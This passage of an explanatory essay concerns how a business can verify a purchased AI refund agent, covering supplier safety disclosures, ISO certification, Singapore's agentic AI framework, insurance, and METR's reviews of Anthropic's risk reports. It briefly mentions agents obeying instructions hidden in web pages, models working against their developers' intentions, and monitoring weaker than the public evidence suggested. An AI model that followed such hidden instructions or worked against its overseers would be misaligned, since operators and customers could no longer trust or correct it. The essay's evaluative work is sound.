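A retailer that buys its agent might prefer to rely on the supplier's tests, but Staufer and colleagues found few published results. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a published safety document about the agent itself, rather than the model inside it, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. For the business platforms, the researchers could not find two-thirds of the safety information they looked for.

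The researchers searched only public sources and did not test the agents. Suppliers may well show results to customers under a confidentiality agreement. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four of the 30 made substantive comments. The data is also nearly a year old.

Even full disclosure wouldn't show whether an agent applies this retailer's returns policy properly. A safety document might report how often the agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page, which the retailer should certainly want to know as well. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as a joint product. The supplier can't foresee every use, and the customer can't inspect how the underlying model behaves. Only the retailer has both its policy and its complaints, so it is in the best position to test how the agent handles them.

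### Certificates, frameworks and insurance

Certificates are much more common than test results. Staufer and colleagues found at least one documented compliance standard for 25 of the 30 agents. HubSpot, for instance, lists compliance with European and American privacy rules and a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines how a service company protects its systems and data. HubSpot also reports that an outside firm tried to break into the product, but publishes neither the methods nor the results.

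ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, is more relevant because it sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, its risk assessments and who is responsible for what. A certificate means that an auditor found such a management system in place, but the standard sets no pass rate, so certification doesn't establish what share of refunds the firm's agent gets right. Certification can still help the retailer, because a firm that has to monitor and review its own AI should have records the retailer can ask to see.

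Singapore's government launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists four parts: assessing and bounding risks upfront, making people meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling users to act responsibly. Limits on an agent's powers belong to the first part, so a firm that relied on them alone would address only one of the four parts. The government updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

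Singapore's framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The guidance covers agents that organisations buy as well as those they build. A retailer in Singapore whose bought agent pays the wrong customer therefore can't expect the supplier's certificate to free it from accountability.

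Insurance can pay for a failure without making it less likely, and it makes little sense for frequent small losses. If a retailer's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, gets 2 percent wrong and loses $60 on each error, the errors cost $12,000 a month, and an insurer would have to charge more than that to stay in business. An insurer that couldn't tell whether the failure rate was 2 percent or 6 percent would have to allow for monthly losses of up to $36,000. It would charge more, refuse cover or ask for test results, so a retailer with a good record should get cheaper cover.

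Insurance is more useful for rare disasters, such as an agent that reveals thousands of customers' addresses. A suite of 50 tasks provides almost no information about an event that happens once in a million runs, and a cap on refunds doesn't prevent such a leak. The insurer will also find the event hard to price, but it can spread the cost over many firms.

### What METR's reviews of Anthropic added

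An outside reviewer can examine evidence that a supplier won't publish. METR, the evaluation group behind the study of code that passes its tests, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. The subject is far removed from refunds, but these reviews are the best recent examples and show in unusual detail what an outsider can and can't contribute.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the model's use inside the company. METR objected that the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" in its summary. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on Anthropic's report alone, but accepted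 it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Anthropic's next report covered models in use up to July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed for METR the danger that a model might seriously work against its developers' intentions. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

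The reason a risk is low matters as much as the risk itself, and a reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would have missed that reason. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, the reassurance no longer applies once a more capable one arrives. Similarly, if a refund agent has lost little money because it could pay only $20 at a time, its record doesn't show that it is safe with $500.

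Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR changed some of the review's wording but none of its conclusions.

Anthropic has since given METR much more access. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access like that of employees. Six people from METR received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The first results appeared on 5 November. METR again judged the risk from automated research to be low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) added that the July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning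 threshold.

This time readers could check less of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table describing what it could and couldn't discuss. The deeper access probably made METR's judgement better informed, but outsiders now have to take much of the evidence on trust.

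Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR, an outside evaluator, has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. He also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic's published criteria for evaluators include expertise and independence, and rule out owning shares in the company under review, but friendships are harder to rule out. These are fair objections to treating METR as a regulator, but they are less damaging to its particular findings, several of which were unwelcome to Anthropic.

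In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A more independent reviewer would face the same problem. Accountants can audit a company's books because they agree on what correct books look like. Reviewers of catastrophic risk still depend heavily on judgement, so hiding the evidence behind their judgement is especially harmful.

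Reviewing a refund agent should be much easier. Most refunds have a right answer, so a reviewer could draw 300 runs at random, grade them against the returns policy and compare her results with the retailer's. She could also look for the kind of mistake METR found, such as runs counted as passes with no recorded identity check. She would need the traces, the policy and the freedom to report her findings, so a retailer that has kept no records would have little to show her.
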